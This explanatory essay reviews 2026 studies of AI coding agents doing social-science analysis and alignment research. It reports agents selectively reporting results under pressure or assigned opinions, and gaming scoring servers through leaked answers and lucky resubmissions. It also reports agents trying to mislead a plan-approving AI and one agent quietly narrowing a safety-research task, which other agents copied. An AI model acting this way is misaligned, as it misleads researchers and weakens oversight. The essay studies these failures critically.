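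The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, and their conclusions did not follow closely from their estimates. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of a team's results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in what the teams concluded.

Borjas and Breznau (2026) reanalysed the data to see whether the researchers' own views had affected their results. Anti-immigration teams tended to find that immigration erodes support for welfare, and pro-immigration teams tended to find the opposite. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) puts the average gap between the two camps, 42 teams in all, at 0.028, which means that for each extra percentage point of immigrants in the population, their estimates of the change in support for welfare differed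 by 2.8 percentage points.

Anti-immigration teams more often combined the stock measure with a narrower set of countries and a single survey question. Pro-immigration teams tended to use flows, more countries and combined scales. A competent researcher could defend any of these choices, so the teams were exercising discretion rather than making errors, and they may not have noticed they were doing it.

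Borjas and Breznau could not assign beliefs to people, though, and teams with different politics may also differ in training or discipline. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) points out that the 2022 study found no strong link between the same teams' prior beliefs and their results. Two analyses of one dataset therefore disagree on whether belief matters. The teams' verdicts also differed less than their estimates. By Alizadeh and colleagues' count, only 8 of 72 teams declared the hypothesis supported, and anti-immigration teams did so no more often than neutral ones (2 of 24 in each group).

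### The same task for two coding agents

In June 2026, Alizadeh and colleagues reported giving this task to Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.7 model, and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.5. Each agent did the task twenty times, without human intervention or memory of earlier runs. In each run, the agent wrote a plan of up to 750 words before running any analysis, then carried out the plan and chose "support", "lack of support" or "not testable" as its verdict. The researchers told the agents that the earlier study had found no general effect and instructed them not to tune their results.

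The researchers randomly selected 20 of the human teams for comparison. A result counts as significant here if its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, excludes zero.

| | Estimates per team or run | Significantly negative | Not significant | Significantly positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human teams | 16 | 22% | 59% | 19% |
| Claude Code | 53 | 19% | 77% | 4% |
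| Codex | 18 | 23% | 61% | 16% |

Most estimates in all three groups showed no clear effect. Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 2 of its 20 runs and Codex in 3, which is close to the human rate.

Alizadeh and colleagues describe the agents' estimates as broadly aligned with the human ones, which is fair, with some exceptions. The human teams' significant results split almost evenly between negative and positive, while Claude Code's were negative five times as often as positive. The researchers also compared seven outcomes separately (the six questions and a combined scale) and found that Claude Code's estimates differed from the human ones on three and Codex's on two. They detected no difference on the other outcomes, but this doesn't prove that the estimates match.

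The agents' specifications also resembled each other more than they resembled the human teams' specifications. The researchers coded each specification as a list of up to 174 yes-or-no choices and measured the overlap between pairs of lists on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The typical overlap between a Claude Code specification and a Codex one was 0.55. Claude Code specifications typically overlapped with human ones by 0.38, and Codex specifications by 0.45. Two Codex specifications typically overlapped by 0.70, compared with about 0.45 for two human ones. Human teams made 32 choices that neither agent ever made, such as adding several Eastern European countries.

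A lead researcher who has Codex do an analysis twice probably gets less independent results than two people would produce, and using Claude Code as the second analyst helps only partly. Both agents departed from the human teams in the same direction on the combined scale. If their shared way of building that scale had been a mistake, comparing the two agents would not have revealed it.

### An instruction to find support

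The researchers then ran each agent twenty more times with an extra instruction. It asked the agent to explore alternative defensible approaches and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis". (The paper's methods section describes this condition differently, as an audit of the earlier null result.)

With the instruction, Claude Code found support in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2, while Codex's supportive verdicts rose from 3 to 5. Claude Code's estimates hardly changed. The share that was significantly negative rose from about 19% to 26%, a difference that chance could explain. Someone comparing only the estimates would have concluded that the instruction had almost no effect.

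The result is easier to understand given that a normal run of Claude Code produces about 53 estimates, of which roughly ten are significantly negative. An agent can report support by writing its conclusion around those ten, without computing anything new. This is the same problem as the twenty tests, except that all the results are still in the files, where anyone can read them.

A decision rule is supposed to prevent this. In the normal condition, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans contained one. Under one such rule, the hypothesis counts as supported if at least four of the six survey questions give a negative estimate with p below 0.05. If a run got five negative estimates, only two of them significant, the agent would have to report a lack of support. Without the rule, it could accurately report that five of the six estimates point in the predicted direction, two of them significantly, and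 call this support.

When the researchers asked for support, only 8 of the 20 plans contained a rule, and the number with a strict rule of the four-out-of-six kind fell from six to two. Alizadeh and colleagues therefore attribute the flipped verdicts to Claude Code leaving the rule out rather than loosening it, which they found in only three runs. In one of these, the agent decided that it was enough for 16 of 18 estimates to be in the right direction, whether or not they were significant.

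Their own counts suggest that this is only part of the explanation.

| Claude Code's runs | Plan had a rule | Supportive verdicts | Plan had no rule | Supportive verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal instructions | 11 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Asked to find support | 8 | 6 to 8 | 12 | 10 to 12 |

Leaving rules out of plans does not by itself explain the eighteen supportive verdicts. At the normal rate of two supportive verdicts in nine, the twelve runs without a rule would have produced about three. Codex also counts against this explanation, because none of its normal plans contained a rule, yet it found support in only 3 of 20 runs.

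The more important omission was in the conclusions at the end of the run. Claude Code quoted a rule from the plan in ten of its normal conclusions, but in only two when asked to find support. Eight of the runs asked to find support had written down a rule, so at least six of them reached a verdict without quoting it. The abstract of Study 329 departed from its protocol in a similar way. Writing a rule into the plan therefore does little good unless someone checks the verdict against it.

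Although the estimates were steady overall, the agents' methods and the mix of results changed a good deal. Claude Code's use of ordinary linear regression fell from 60% of its specifications to 22%, and its use of clustered standard errors fell from 36% to 20%. Clustering accounts for people in the same country sharing an immigration figure. Without it, results usually look more certain than they are, unless the new method handles the problem another way. Codex's significantly positive estimates, which contradict the hypothesis, fell from 16% to 5%. Alizadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that the instruction was not steering Codex. That seems backwards, because someone seeking support for the hypothesis would want fewer contrary results, though the drop may be due to chance.

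Claude Code did as it was told, so a lead researcher who typed that instruction would have no grounds for complaint. But anyone who reads the conclusion without seeing the instruction is misled. Consulting biostatisticians get such requests too, but nobody gave the 73 human teams this instruction, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have complied less.

### Agents with opinions

Alizadeh and colleagues also tested a milder prompt. It began by describing the agent as a social scientist who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and who favours tougher immigration laws, but it did not request any particular result. The average estimate barely changed for either agent, moving from −0.008 to −0.007 on a standardised scale. Supportive verdicts rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, increases too small to distinguish from chance.

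A month later, Miao and colleagues reported that assigned beliefs do shift estimates substantially. They used Claude Code with a different model, Sonnet 4.6, and survey data from the same programme. Twenty agents got a persona with strong views in favour of tougher immigration laws, and twenty got one in favour of looser laws. Both prompts ended with the same request to analyse the data rigorously.

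Each agent worked in ten rounds, fitting ten models in each and using the results to decide what to try next. After the tenth round it picked one of its hundred models as its main finding. The average gap between the two sides' main findings was 0.020, or 72% of the gap between the human camps. A smaller gap remained when the researchers shuffled the immigration figures to remove any real effect. They repeated the experiment with questions about coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight, and agents with opposing personas diverged on all of them.

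The researchers logged every step, so they could see how the gap arose. In one case, two agents got nearly the same result from a simple regression, a small negative link between immigration and support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent noted it as a consistent pattern. The pro-immigration agent wrote that the method "likely suffers from cross-country confounds", meaning countries with more immigrants may also differ in other ways, and planned to control for those differences.

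That is a good objection, but raising it only against unwelcome results is one-sided checking. The remedy, controlling for stable differences between countries, didn't especially help the pro-immigration side. Across all the agents' specifications, it made a positive estimate somewhat less likely. But an agent with dozens of models still to fit can try something else, and pro-immigration agents more often used flow measures of immigration, which tended to give positive estimates.

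Most of these analyses passed review. A second AI agent, Codex with GPT-5.4, checked all 160 main findings from the four questions for major errors and passed 137 (86%). People with doctoral-level training in statistics reviewed 40, and a majority of the three reviewers passed 31 (78%), although reviewers often disagreed. The reviewers saw a summary of the chosen analysis, much as a journal's readers would, but did not see the other ninety-nine analyses.

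The 72% figure is the one most likely to be quoted from this study, and there is some reason to doubt it. The persona gap was close to zero in the first round and grew later, so a shorter experiment would have given a much lower figure. The agent and human gaps also stop matching when each estimate is divided by its standard error, which gives a measure of how strongly the data seem to support it. On that scale, Miao and colleagues found that the gap between the agents was about nine times the human one. The human figure is also uncertain. The researchers sorted the human teams by how strongly they believed the hypothesis, which isn't quite the same as opposing immigration. An average over 42 teams can also change a lot because of a few extreme values, such as the estimate of −0.35 from one anti-immigration team.

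The experiment shows that assigning an agent an opinion can change which result it reports, even when no one asks for that result. Rosenthal's labels had the same effect on his students, but this experiment also has a record of what each agent tried before reporting.

### Why one study found a shift and the other did not

Both experiments asked about the same hypothesis and drew on the same survey programme, but they had little else in common.

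| | Alizadeh and colleagues | Miao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 | Sonnet 4.6, with a repeat on GPT-5.4 |
| Order of work | Plan first, then run the planned analyses | Ten rounds, with all earlier results in view |
| Belief | One sentence at the start of the prompt | A paragraph, plus a reminder every round |
| Comparison | One belief against no belief | Two opposite beliefs |
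| Estimate | Average of everything in a run | One model picked from a hundred |

Some of the disagreement arises from which agents are compared. If two opposite beliefs each shift the estimates by 0.010 from a neutral agent's, the gap between them is 0.020, while the gap between either belief and no belief is 0.010. Averaging all the estimates in a run also hides selection, because each of the fifty estimates that the agent passed over counts as much as each of the few it emphasised.

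The order of work probably matters more. Alizadeh and colleagues made their agents commit to a plan before any results existed, so the agents' beliefs could influence the plan, but the agents could not change it in response to disappointing results. Miao and colleagues' agents were in roughly that position only in the first round, when opposing personas produced nearly identical estimates. The estimates diverged once the agents could see results and respond to them, and diverged further when the agents picked a main finding. On this reading, the two studies agree where their conditions overlap.

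Seeing the results can't be the whole explanation, however. Bertran and colleagues also let their agents look at results and revise their analyses. One persona suspected that the hypothesis was false and another was convinced that it was true, but the share of runs that found support differed only modestly between them. Perhaps a larger difference also requires a long search, since an agent that can stop after a few reasonable models has fewer results to choose from. Miao and colleagues required a hundred models from every agent, told it to recall its perspective at the start of each round, and described it as trusting its own judgement about which findings were most credible.

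None of the three teams changed the order of work while keeping everything else the same, so this is an inference from their designs. Miao and colleagues tried a partial version in one repeat, fixing the outcome and the immigration measure in advance, and the gap persisted. A plan that leaves the countries, controls and statistical method open evidently still allows the gap to arise.

### Requests that agents refuse, and requests that they don't

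Bertran and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 4,946 runs. They used four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3) and did not use the immigration data. One of their three datasets came from an earlier many-analyst study on whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players, in which 20 of 29 human teams had found significant evidence of bias. Another came from a trial of whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and the third came from American election surveys. The researchers specified in advance which quantity to estimate, so the agents could not disagree merely because they measured different things.

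Besides the neutral, doubtful and convinced personas, two others sought confirmation. The researchers told the first that the job was a "red-team stress test" of how far the data could support the hypothesis. They instructed it to search specifications exhaustively, prefer one-sided tests and present the most supportive defensible result as the main one. The second got the same prompt, plus an order not to mention any of this in the report and a passage in capitals saying that it must maximise the evidence and that the user didn't care how.

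The share of runs that found support differed between the doubtful persona and the most aggressive one by 34 percentage points on the election surveys and by 66 on the programming trial. So asking for a search had far more effect than stating an opinion, which fits what happened to Claude Code's verdicts on immigration.

A separate AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the full transcript of every run and rejected a third of them. It rejected 23% of the neutral runs and 57% of the most aggressive ones, in which the user had demanded support no matter what. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the differences in support but did not remove them. Unlike Miao and colleagues' reviewers, the auditor could see what the agent had tried before settling on a result, but it still accepted the other 43% of the most aggressive runs.

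Some runs were rejected for reasons unrelated to pressure. In pilot runs, a few agents wrote confident reports of results they had never computed, and others recalled the published findings about referees instead of analysing the data. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst's ability to find the right answer from its ability to stick to that answer under pressure. The neutral runs failed 23% of the time without any pressure, so a lead researcher who sees a wrong result can't assume that someone asked for it.

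In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (February 2026), Samuel Asher, Janet Malzahn and colleagues gave the two agents four published political science datasets in which the original researchers had found little or no effect, then increased the pressure in steps to see when the agents would give in. According to a summary by Balani and Panda in *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), both agents kept their estimates stable under ordinary prompts. When asked outright for significant results, they refused and called it scientific misconduct. But when the researchers described the same task as reporting the bounds of uncertainty, the agents tried many specifications and produced inflated estimates. The inflation was larger where the research design left more room for choice.

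This helps explain why the agents in Bertran and colleagues' study complied so readily. The phrases "red-team stress test" and "defensible approaches" also make the search sound legitimate. The agents seem to respond more to how a request is worded than to how it would affect the result.

Few lead researchers would type that they don't care how the agent maximises the evidence, so we can infer little about everyday use from the effects of such a prompt. The uncertainty request is more worrying because an honest researcher might well make it. Examining many specifications to see how much the answer varies is good practice if the agent reports all of them, but the agent could report only the favourable results.

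Real pressure may also build up slowly, for example if a lead researcher welcomes some results and questions others without ever stating a preference. All of these experiments put the pressure into written instructions, and none followed a person and an agent working together for weeks.

### Changing the facts and changing the tone

An agent can also do the analysis properly and then describe it badly. Researchers often classify this as sycophancy, loosely the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that the word has no consistent definition, with uses ranging from agreeing with a false claim to praising someone too much. Balani and Panda therefore measured separately whether a model's factual conclusion changed and whether only its tone did.

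The researchers gave a model a finished summary of some statistics and asked it to explain what the data showed. The summary described either a real effect, an apparent effect that was due to response length, a solid finding of no effect, or a study too small to tell. They worded the request in four ways: neutrally, with a request for honesty, with an instruction to be "as brutally critical as possible", and with an instruction to search for any sign of significance. They collected 30 answers for each combination, 480 in all, and had a language model judge them against the correct interpretation.

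With neutral instructions, the model almost never got the facts wrong. When told to be brutally critical of a real effect, it wrongly cast doubt on the effect in 29 of 30 responses, citing the sample size or calling the results suspiciously uniform. When told to look for significance in the study that was too small, it got the conclusion wrong all 30 times. Most of those responses unexpectedly concluded that there was no effect, which a study that small can't establish.

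So the model did not oversell weak results to please the user. In a separate check, the judge found that only 5 of the 480 responses made a result sound better than it was. The bigger danger was excessive criticism. A lead researcher might reasonably ask a second agent to criticise an analysis harshly before publication, and this evidence suggests the agent would do the same to good analyses.

Tone shifted more easily than factual accuracy. Under the brutal instruction, tone shifted in at least 83% of responses for every kind of data, including the data with the misleading effect, where the model got the facts right every time. The paper's abstract, however, describes those data as resisting shifts in both tone and fact. Two of the sixteen combinations account for about two thirds of the factual errors in the paper's table, although the paper describes the errors as falling almost entirely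 into those two. Most of the other errors came from brutal criticism of the small study, where 70% of responses got the conclusion wrong.

The percentages are best treated as rough, because Balani and Panda do not name the model they tested and relied on another model's judgement throughout. They define a tone-only change as one that leaves the factual conclusion essentially correct. Yet when the tested model brutally criticised a real effect, the judge marked 97% of the responses as factually wrong and 100% as changed only in tone, so it must have put nearly all of them in both categories. A better judge would probably still find a large contrast between neutral and brutal instructions, but it might not separate factual changes from changes in tone in the same way.

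### Familiar data and short-lived models

The immigration survey has become a common test case for this research. The human study, the reanalysis by Borjas and Breznau, and both agent experiments on beliefs used data from the same programme. The data suit these experiments because the effect is small and analysts have many choices, but those features also make results easy to steer. When the data clearly favour one answer, an agent asked to find support has fewer results to pick from. For example, Bertran and colleagues took one human team's documented specification for the referee data and let agents fill in the details the team had left unstated. The agents' estimates clustered around the original one.

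Another problem is that the published results of a well-known study may be in a model's training data. This makes the agreement between agents and human teams on immigration less reassuring than Alizadeh and colleagues suggest. They also told their agents that the earlier study had found no effect, but the human teams knew this too, because they had replicated that study before starting their own analyses.

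The models also go out of date quickly. Bertran and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in February 2026, and by June Alizadeh and colleagues were testing Opus 4.7. A newer model may refuse requests that an older one accepted, or be swayed by a different wording. Even two agents of the same generation can behave very differently. The same sentence raised the number of supportive verdicts from 2 to 18 with Claude Code, but only from 3 to 5 with Codex. A lead researcher who had tested only Codex would have concluded that the instruction was nearly harmless.

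## Published accounts of AI agents doing alignment research

Nobody knows the true effect of immigration on support for welfare, so experiments on that question can show agents disagreeing or changing their conclusions, but not how far any of them is from the right answer. In April 2026, Wen and colleagues published a study in which agents at Anthropic worked on an alignment problem with an answer key. The researchers kept the key, so they could score every method the agents proposed and later check whether the scores measured what they seemed to.

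### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may eventually have to train AI systems that know more than they do. Some of their feedback will be wrong, and the system will need to learn what people intended without copying their mistakes. Researchers imitate this situation with two language models. A small model, the weak teacher, labels the training examples and gets many of them wrong. A larger model, the strong student, learns from those labels, and researchers test how far it can outperform its teacher. In the main experiment, both models judged which of two chatbot replies was better.

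Wen and colleagues measured success as "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (achieved − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "achieved" is the student's accuracy after learning from the teacher's labels, "weak" is the teacher's accuracy, and "ceiling" is the student's accuracy after training on the correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60% right and the ceiling is 80%. A student that gets 60% has a PGR of 0, and one that gets 75% has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, for a PGR of 0.75.

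Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best result was 0.23, which would be an accuracy of 64.6% in the example. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97, or 79.4%, in five days. Their combined 800 hours of work cost roughly $18,000.

The two people were only adjusting existing methods, though, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents also put in far more time, since two people working eight hours a day for seven days would total 112 hours. The result shows that Anthropic could buy a lot of progress on this problem at about $22 an hour, but not that an agent is a better researcher than a person with the same freedom and number of attempts.

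### Unlimited attempts

The agents had no access to the answer key, but they could send predictions to a server for scoring as often as they liked. They were good at raising the score without solving the problem. Some found patterns in the data that gave the answers away, so that the teacher's labels no longer mattered. Others used the returned scores to deduce some of the hidden answers. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found another. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very tight, at about ten in hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and kept gaming the score.

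The agents also selected favourable runs. Training a model is partly random, so the same method gives slightly different results each time. In an extreme case, an agent trained many copies of a model, kept the one with the best score, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process. Every score came from the server. This is the problem of the twenty tests, except that luck can accumulate because each generation starts from the previous winner.

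Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test data had in effect become validation data, which is used to choose between methods. The 0.97 is the highest of many scores on those data, so some of it may be luck.

The usual remedy of testing the winning method on new questions wasn't enough here, because new questions of the same kind often contained the same giveaway patterns. In the mathematics data, for example, the most common answer to a problem was often the right one, for new problems as well as old. A method that relied on this pattern would pass the test without learning anything from the teacher.

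In a harder test, the researchers took two methods that agents had developed on chatbot replies and applied them to held-out datasets of mathematics and computer code, which the agents had never worked on. They could adjust the settings but not redesign the methods. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The other method worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied heavily on what the student already knew and the student was much worse at code.

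Most existing methods had scored around 0.2, so even 0.47 was an improvement. But a lead researcher who knew only about the 0.97 score would have expected far too much of the method on code.

The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system. The improvement was half a point, which is within the noise. The method had scored 0.78 in the original experiment and was not the winner, although The Decoder reports that it was, so the result is little evidence of how the winner would have done. Wen and colleagues suspect they set the test up badly, because they asked the model for its preferences in only one simple way. They may be right, but they had not tried the alternatives, and people usually have an explanation of this kind when a promising method fails.

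### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues reported a larger study with better defences against this kind of gaming. It covered ten alignment failures that public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) already measure. They include deception, sycophancy, privacy violations and jailbreaks, in which a model complies with a harmful request because of its wording. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train it out of a small open model. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

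The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the method closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results. With two benchmarks, this is the square root of the product of the two results. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on the other scores 30%, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50%. A method that closes none of the gap on one benchmark scores zero. An agent therefore gains little by exploiting a single badly made benchmark.

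The agents submitted trained models, not lists of answers, and never saw the test questions. Each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before it saw any result, and a second AI had to approve the code. The researchers also hid one entire benchmark for each failure from the agents. On these benchmarks, the agents' top method beat the original model for all ten failures. The gains persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When the researchers had agents work on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

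The researchers used the hidden benchmark to decide which of the leading methods to test further, so its scores may slightly overstate how well the chosen methods work. They did not use Petri, an open-source tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, to select methods. The chosen methods also beat the original models on Petri, for almost every type of failure and conversation length. This is the study's best evidence that the agents had found real improvements, though a small model that has had no treatment for the problem is easy to beat.

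In another of the study's experiments, Petri was the target, so it couldn't also serve as an independent test. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, to see whether a model might align its own successor. In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. It used about 2,400 training examples. In its summary of the study, Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure.

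That comparison is too generous to the agent. The 65% is the best of more than 50 scores on the test the agent was trying to pass, and the early version had already received some alignment training. Anthropic's full procedure also has to deal with problems outside these ten, such as political bias.

### Twenty-eight people and 150 attempts

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 participants who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had published on one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the participants were paid $150 an hour.

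The agents could test an idea, see it fail and revise it, while the people had no chance to improve the ideas they submitted. This mattered a lot for three of the seven failures, where no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for damage to the model's general abilities. Had the people seen those results, they would presumably have tried to fix their ideas.

The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scores. If 150 methods each truly closed 50% of the gap, and chance shifted their measured scores with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best measured score would average about 55%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They suggest that agents could supply promising methods for people to refine, which seems a fair reading.

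Anthropic's summary is less careful in its chart about deception, which compares 85% of the gap closed by the automated researchers with 20% closed by the human ones. The 85% is the result of the agents' search, averaged over several runs, but the 20% is the average of the proposals from six people. According to the same page, Claude's best method performed 20% better than the best human proposal, which would put that proposal at around 65% or 70%. Both comparisons may be accurate, but anyone who looks only at the chart will think the agents did four times as well. An AI agent may have had no part in this, since a person could easily have chosen the same averages.

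### Ninety-eight per cent of proposals

For sycophancy, 98% of the methods the agents proposed used the same published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

An agent can steer a conclusion this way even if every number it reports is correct. If nearly all the attempts on sycophancy are variations on one technique, the leaderboard shows which variation works best but very little about the alternatives. A lead researcher could easily mistake it for a survey of the field and conclude that the technique is the best one available. Rechecking the scores would not expose the mistake, just as a second person classifying stars at Harvard would not have noticed that Cannon's scheme left out the width of the lines.

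The convergence may be partly justified, because the technique works. The agents also switched to preference optimisation on two problems, jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, once it scored better.

Chen and colleagues checked whether the agents were missing anything by running two more searches, one on sycophancy and one on power seeking, in which an agent could proceed only if an AI judge considered its idea new enough. Both winning methods did at least as well on the benchmarks as those from the ordinary runs. On Petri, an independent test, the new method for power seeking did much better and the one for sycophancy did worse, so in one of the two cases the ordinary search had apparently missed a method that was better by that test. Two runs are too few to show how often this happens, but they show that a search can overlook a good method even while its score rises steadily.

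Chen and colleagues attribute the convergence to the research literature. Before the agents began, four other agents wrote them a survey of earlier work. When the researchers removed the survey in an experiment on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each condition was run only once, so the size of the drop is uncertain. If the drop is real, the survey makes the agents better at the task while also making them converge.

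Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their scores. The 30 runs that began this way did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own ideas. However, all the agents read a survey of the same literature, so even those that chose their own ideas were using human ones. The AI judge also rated the human ideas slightly less novel, giving them 36 for sycophancy and 41 for power seeking, compared with 39 and 42 for the agents' ordinary winners.

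In the April study, the nine agents kept exploring different approaches and reached a higher score faster when each was given a different starting direction. Without these directions, they soon settled on a few approaches. In the August study, giving five agents different human ideas made no difference to the score. The two studies used different tasks and models, so it isn't clear when giving agents different starting points helps.

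### Thirty-nine flagged attempts

After the August runs, an AI monitor searched the transcripts of all 1,601 attempts for cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 read each suspicious one in full. It confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model and hoped for a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, it had built training data that imitated the benchmarks, and in eight it had tried to mislead the AI that approved its plans. (Some attempts involved more than one kind.)

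Resubmitting a model until it scores well by chance is a form of selection, while misleading the reviewer is closer to fraud because the agent misdescribes what it is doing. Only resubmission ever worked. One lucky rerun of an already effective method reached the top three on its leaderboard, but Chen and colleagues did not include any flagged method in their results, so the cheating they found did not change their conclusions.

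But the 39 attempts are only those the monitor caught, so they are a minimum, like the copying at the Almanac. The same model did the research and confirmed the cases, so it may have had the same blind spots in both roles. The search also depended on agents writing down what they were doing. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's misbehaviour still tends to appear in its reasoning, but it warns that this might not be true of future models.

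Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026, one of a series in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models, gives one reason for doubt. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's admission that some of its training had accidentally exposed models' reasoning to the system that calculated their rewards. A model trained this way may learn to write reasoning that looks good to a grader. The company estimates that this exposure happened in 0.27% of the relevant training episodes for Opus 4.8 and 5.1% of those for Claude Mythos Preview. The figure for Opus 4.8 is low enough that the monitor probably still worked, but Anthropic had more than once believed it had removed almost all of these leaks and then found others.

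### Debugging its own tests

Anthropic has also disclosed two incidents from its ordinary research. In February 2026, it released Claude Opus 4.6, the model that did the research in the April study. In the system card, the document that accompanies a new model, Anthropic reported that its staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug its own evaluation software, and also to analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model "could influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities".

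This was an opportunity to affect a conclusion, but Anthropic did not report that any result had changed. It judged that the risk was not significant, on the grounds that its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous and coherent aims of its own, and that it had found no evidence of such aims in Opus 4.6. The second reason is a little circular, because some of the evidence for it may have come from evaluations that the model had helped to repair. But the company also looked at the model's internal workings, observed it in trial use and brought in outside testers.

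The model could distort the results without bad intentions on its part or the engineers'. If engineers ask it to investigate only the alarming scores, it will fix the bugs that make it look dangerous and leave the ones that make it look safe, which is again one-sided checking. Anthropic also warns of a more mundane risk than misalignment, that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

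At least one important conclusion in the system card depended little on this software. Anthropic had to decide whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model had roughly reached the thresholds on the automated tests, so the company could no longer use them to rule this out. It relied mainly on its staff's impressions, including a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could do it. A bug in the evaluation software would not have changed their answers directly, though a survey of 16 of the developer's own employees is also imperfect evidence.

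thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the reaction of Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, who credited Anthropic with publishing more than most companies would but called for independent evaluators "with real authority". An outside evaluator would remove the most awkward part of the arrangement, in which a model helps to repair its own exam. It would not remove one-sided checking if the evaluator investigated only the surprising scores.

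### Three days in a notebook

In the other incident, agents did change the course of the research. Anthropic disclosed the incident in its August Risk Report, published on 14 August and covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Anthropic had asked a group of Claude agents to look for training data that seems harmless to a monitor but makes a model misaligned. This is useful safety research because a developer needs to know what its filters might miss. The fullest account is *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on yage.ai. The agents shared a notebook, and an automated system scored the datasets they produced. One agent recognised that the work was legitimate research in a controlled setting but was still uneasy about designing data to get past safety monitoring. It decided to refine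 existing techniques rather than search for new ones, and wrote this in the notebook. Other agents read the entry and did the same.

The scores still looked normal, but after three days someone thought progress was slower than expected, opened the notebook and found the explanation. The scores presumably stayed normal because refining old techniques still produced better datasets and the scoring did not measure whether the techniques were new.

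The researchers wanted to know what kinds of harmful data could slip past a monitor. If the agents had stopped looking for new kinds and nobody had checked, the researchers might have wrongly concluded from the short list of findings that few existed, which would have made the developer too confident in its filters. In this incident the agents observably affected the results the researchers were watching, but there is no evidence that a false conclusion followed.

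This case fairly closely resembles that of Roth's hospital observers, who also withheld effort without it showing in the agreement score that was supposed to measure their work. But the observers pretended to have done the work, whereas the agent recorded its decision in plain language where any of the researchers could have read it.

thezvi has some sympathy for the agent and asks whether Anthropic really wants a model that will readily invent new ways to make other models misaligned. On this view a refusal is acceptable but should be open, and what happened was mostly a failure of process. That seems right. A lead researcher who knows about a refusal can give the work to someone else or explain why it matters. The agent should have told a person directly, but the researchers had also given the agents a notebook and then gone three days without reading it.

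### Research without a score

In both of Anthropic's studies, the agents could tell from a score which result mattered most. Most research has no such score, and Chen and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to open-ended work that is hard to supervise. When Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues had agents work on open questions, one complaint about the resulting papers was that their conclusions did not follow from the evidence.

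Without a score, whoever writes the summary has to decide which result matters. An agent that decides badly could give the lead researcher a summary that omits the most important result, even though every sentence in it is correct.

Although Chen and colleagues' study had a score, AI systems also approved the agents' code, rated the novelty of their ideas and looked for cheating. A model might prefer work that resembles its own, which would make its approval weaker evidence than that of a competent person with no stake in the work.

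### Mostly Anthropic's account

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the models and benefits if people believe they can do research reliably. The company has published many findings that don't help its case, including the tricks its researchers failed to predict and the method that gave no measurable improvement in production. It has also released the code for both studies, so outsiders can repeat the main experiments.

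Outsiders can't repeat the incidents, and they know only about the ones Anthropic chose to disclose. According to the yage.ai post, Anthropic fully redacted one entry in its list of safety failures, citing public safety. Other developers' agents may also have quietly dropped part of a task, and those developers may not have noticed or may not have published it. The two incidents therefore don't show how often such failures happen, or that Anthropic's agents are worse than anyone else's.

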